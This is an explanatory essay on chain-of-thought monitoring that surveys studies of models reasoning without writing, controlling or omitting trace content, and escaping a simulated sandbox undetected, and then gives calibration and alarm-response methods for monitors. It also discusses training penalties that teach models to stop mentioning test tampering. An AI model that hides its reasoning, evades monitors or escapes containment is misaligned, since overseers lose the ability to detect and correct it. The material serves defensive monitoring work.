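A monitor can read only what the model writes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that could make a monitor less useful: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. They found that models reason better without writing when their base model (the model before further training) has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

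Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect models to become harder to monitor as they get more capable. Better text prediction is a basic goal of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid the first problem. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026), draganover collected further evidence for the link and urged all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

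Models quickly got better at controlling their written reasoning during 2026. In March, OpenAI published a study called *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. In September, the system card for Astra reported how often models followed instructions about their own reasoning. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent.

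A model that can control its trace does not necessarily use that ability to hide anything. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models on six of Guan and colleagues' evaluations. The correlation between control and monitorability depended on the kind of evaluation and on whether the model had to add something to its reasoning, change its style or leave something out. A high control score is therefore a reason to test monitorability directly.

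The direct tests also showed a decline in Astra's monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less monitorable than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its trace. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that the decline held at most output lengths even when the monitor saw everything. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that limit, because a model can write useful, innocent-looking notes without stating their purpose.

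Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This may well be evidence of better alignment, as OpenAI claims, but a model that revealed less would also receive fewer flags, so the count alone can't show which explanation is right.

Britain's AISI found similar trends across developers. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. (In a shorter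 test for Astra's system card, AISI had warned that its estimate might be too high if the model had seen the problems in training.)

Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Explicit instructions are already a concern for steered traces, since an attacker's prompt consists of instructions.

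Another AISI test used monitors with access only to the model's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. OpenAI, in contrast, reported that action-only monitoring worked better on Astra than on its predecessor. The results come from different models and tasks, but monitoring actions alone may not be enough when an operator can no longer rely on the trace.

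### Penalties that change only the wording

Training can accidentally make traces less informative. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, such as tampering with a test, and mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model can then avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts. If it used to take 100 shortcuts and discuss 90 of them, and now takes 80 and discusses 30, the number discussed has fallen by two-thirds but the number taken by only a fifth. Counting only the discussed shortcuts would therefore overestimate how much the model had improved.

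An average monitorability score might not catch this kind of change. OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning during training, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses what OpenAI's tests could have missed. A model might have mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1 per cent of its traces before the training and never afterwards. If nothing else about the traces changed, the score would stay the same. To notice the loss, a tester would need to have seen the goal in the old model's traces, and would have to read about 3,000 of them to be fairly sure of seeing it even once.

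### What an update does to the reference

The same changes affect a control chart, but not all of them change its false-alarm rate, so an operator who checks only that rate after an update can miss a large loss of recall.

| Change in the model | Likely effect on normal traces | Likely effect on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| It does more reasoning without writing | Shorter traces with larger jumps between steps | Less evidence per attack |
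| It controls its wording better | Little, unless the prompt asks for it | Lower recall with the same false-alarm rate |
| Training has penalised some kinds of reasoning | Some phrases and topics become rare | An outdated reference, and more silent steering |
| It predicts text better | Lower entropy and surprisal | Fewer alarms and longer delays, if the chart looks for increases |

Shorter traces allow only a slightly lower threshold. The earlier chart, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 11.3, flags 1 per cent of normal 5,000-token traces and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 23 tokens. If an update cuts normal traces to 2,000 tokens, a threshold of 10.3 keeps the rate at 1 per cent and reduces the delay to 21 tokens. But a 40-token steered passage that shrinks in the same proportion would be only 16 tokens long, and would usually end before the alarm.

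The chart is also very sensitive to the position of its centre line. Suppose an update raises the average normal score by 0.2 standard deviations and the operator doesn't adjust the chart. By Siegmund's approximation, the average run length on normal data drops from about 500,000 tokens to about 10,000, and the share of 5,000-token traces flagged by mistake rises from 1 to about 40 per cent, which the operator will notice at once.

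A fall of 0.2 standard deviations in the scores is easier to overlook, because false alarms nearly disappear and the detector may seem to have improved. But steered text that used to score one standard deviation above the centre line now scores 0.8 above it, so the delay in detecting it grows from 23 tokens to about 36, close to the full length of a 40-token passage.

The operator should therefore recalibrate after every update to the model that writes the traces or the one that scores them, and after a change to the system prompt, the reasoning effort or the way the software samples tokens. Re-scoring a saved set of traces, as in Li's method, shows whether the scorer has changed. Some further checks cover the rest:

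1. Have the new model answer a saved set of normal prompts, and compare the lengths, average scores and correlations with the old ones.
2. Run the old threshold on about 1,000 of the new traces. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about ten alarms are normal, and 20 or more would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. (At a target of 0.01 per cent, this check shows only gross changes.)
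3. Set a new threshold once there are enough new traces. Until then, send alarms to a second check and don't let them block anything automatically.
4. Repeat a fixed set of attacks, add new ones, and measure recall for the chart and the second model separately.
5. Compare a monitor that reads the trace with one that sees only actions. If the gap has narrowed because the first has got worse, the trace has become less informative.

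*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish measurements of this kind. It lists five conditions that monitoring needs, with an indicator for each. It treats the conditions as a chain, so when several indicators worsen together, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Outside operators would benefit most from these reports because they often can't see what a developer changed in training.

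### After the alarm

The response to a flagged trace should depend on what the model is about to do. A suspicious answer to a library problem can wait for a check, but the software should at least pause the agent before it sends a suspicious email, which may be impossible to recall.

| Response | Cost when the alarm is false |
|---|---|
| Stop the task | The user loses the work, and an agent may leave a job half done |
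| Rerun without the suspect material | A second run, and a worse answer if the material was legitimate |
| Use a stronger check | More computing power and a delay |
| Ask a person | Minutes of someone's time, and another person reads the user's data |

Stopping is fast and needs no further judgement. It makes sense only if the harm it prevents outweighs the work it destroys. If $p$ is the share of alarms that are real, $H$ the harm that a stop prevents and $C$ the cost of stopping an honest task, the condition is

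$$pH > (1-p)\,C.$$

If one alarm in 100 is a real attack and a wrongful stop delays the user by 15 minutes, stopping on every alarm is justified only if each prevented attack is worth more than about 25 hours of the user's time. This is easily true for an agent that could leak a customer database, but not for a homework helper. Pausing has a much smaller $C$, so it is often the better first step.

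Rerunning the model with and without the suspect material can show whether that material changed the answer. If the model gives 59 in five runs with the web page and 65 in five runs without it, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the five 59s would all fall in the runs with the page only once in 252 times if the page had no effect. A single rerun is much weaker evidence, since the answer varies between runs anyway. An agent's reruns should take place in a simulation, so that it doesn't repeat real actions such as sending an email.

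But a legitimate page can also change the answer, which is often why the user wanted the model to read it. If the library's real website explains that one volume per shelf is a catalogue, the rerun without it gives the wrong answer. This will happen often with a detector like STAR, whose false alarms come from harmless traces that rely heavily on their input. The rerun shows what influenced the answer, but someone still has to decide whether that influence was legitimate.

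A gentler option is to keep the material and remind the model not to follow instructions in it. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a short warning of this kind, which sharply reduced successful injections. If the alarm is false, the model can still use the page's facts, so the user loses little. The reminder is less suited to the catalogues, because the planted sentence there is a false claim, not an instruction.

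A stronger check is a sensible default for most alarms because it delays an honest user only briefly. The operator can use a more capable monitor, give the monitor more time to reason, or ask the original model follow-up questions. These checks use no compute on traces that raise no alarm. Checking everything uses a lot of compute. OpenAI runs its misalignment monitor on all of Astra's external tool use and reports a "significant compute cost".

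It is best to have people review only the cases where a mistake would be serious or the automated checks disagree. Reviewers who almost never see an attack may start to approve everything. Mixing known attacks into their queue would show whether they are still reading carefully. Reviewers should get the source page, the tool logs and the result of any rerun, because a fluent trace can be as persuasive to a person as to a model.

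Sometimes the user is the best person to ask. If the suspect text came from a web page, the user is probably honest and may know the answer. The user can read a question like "According to the library's site, one volume on each shelf is a catalogue. Should I leave those out?" in a few seconds, so little time is lost if the alarm was false.
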